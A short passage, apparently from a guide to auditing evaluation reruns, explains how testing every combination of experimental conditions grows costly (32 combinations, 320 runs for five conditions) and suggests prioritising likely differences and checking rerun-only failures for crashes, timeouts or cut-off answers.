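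Testing all four combinations of two conditions avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each further condition. Five conditions with two options each have 32 combinations, which would take 320 runs at ten runs per combination. An auditor with a smaller budget can start with the differences most likely to matter, and check a few tasks that failed only in the reruns for crashes, timeouts or cut-off answers.
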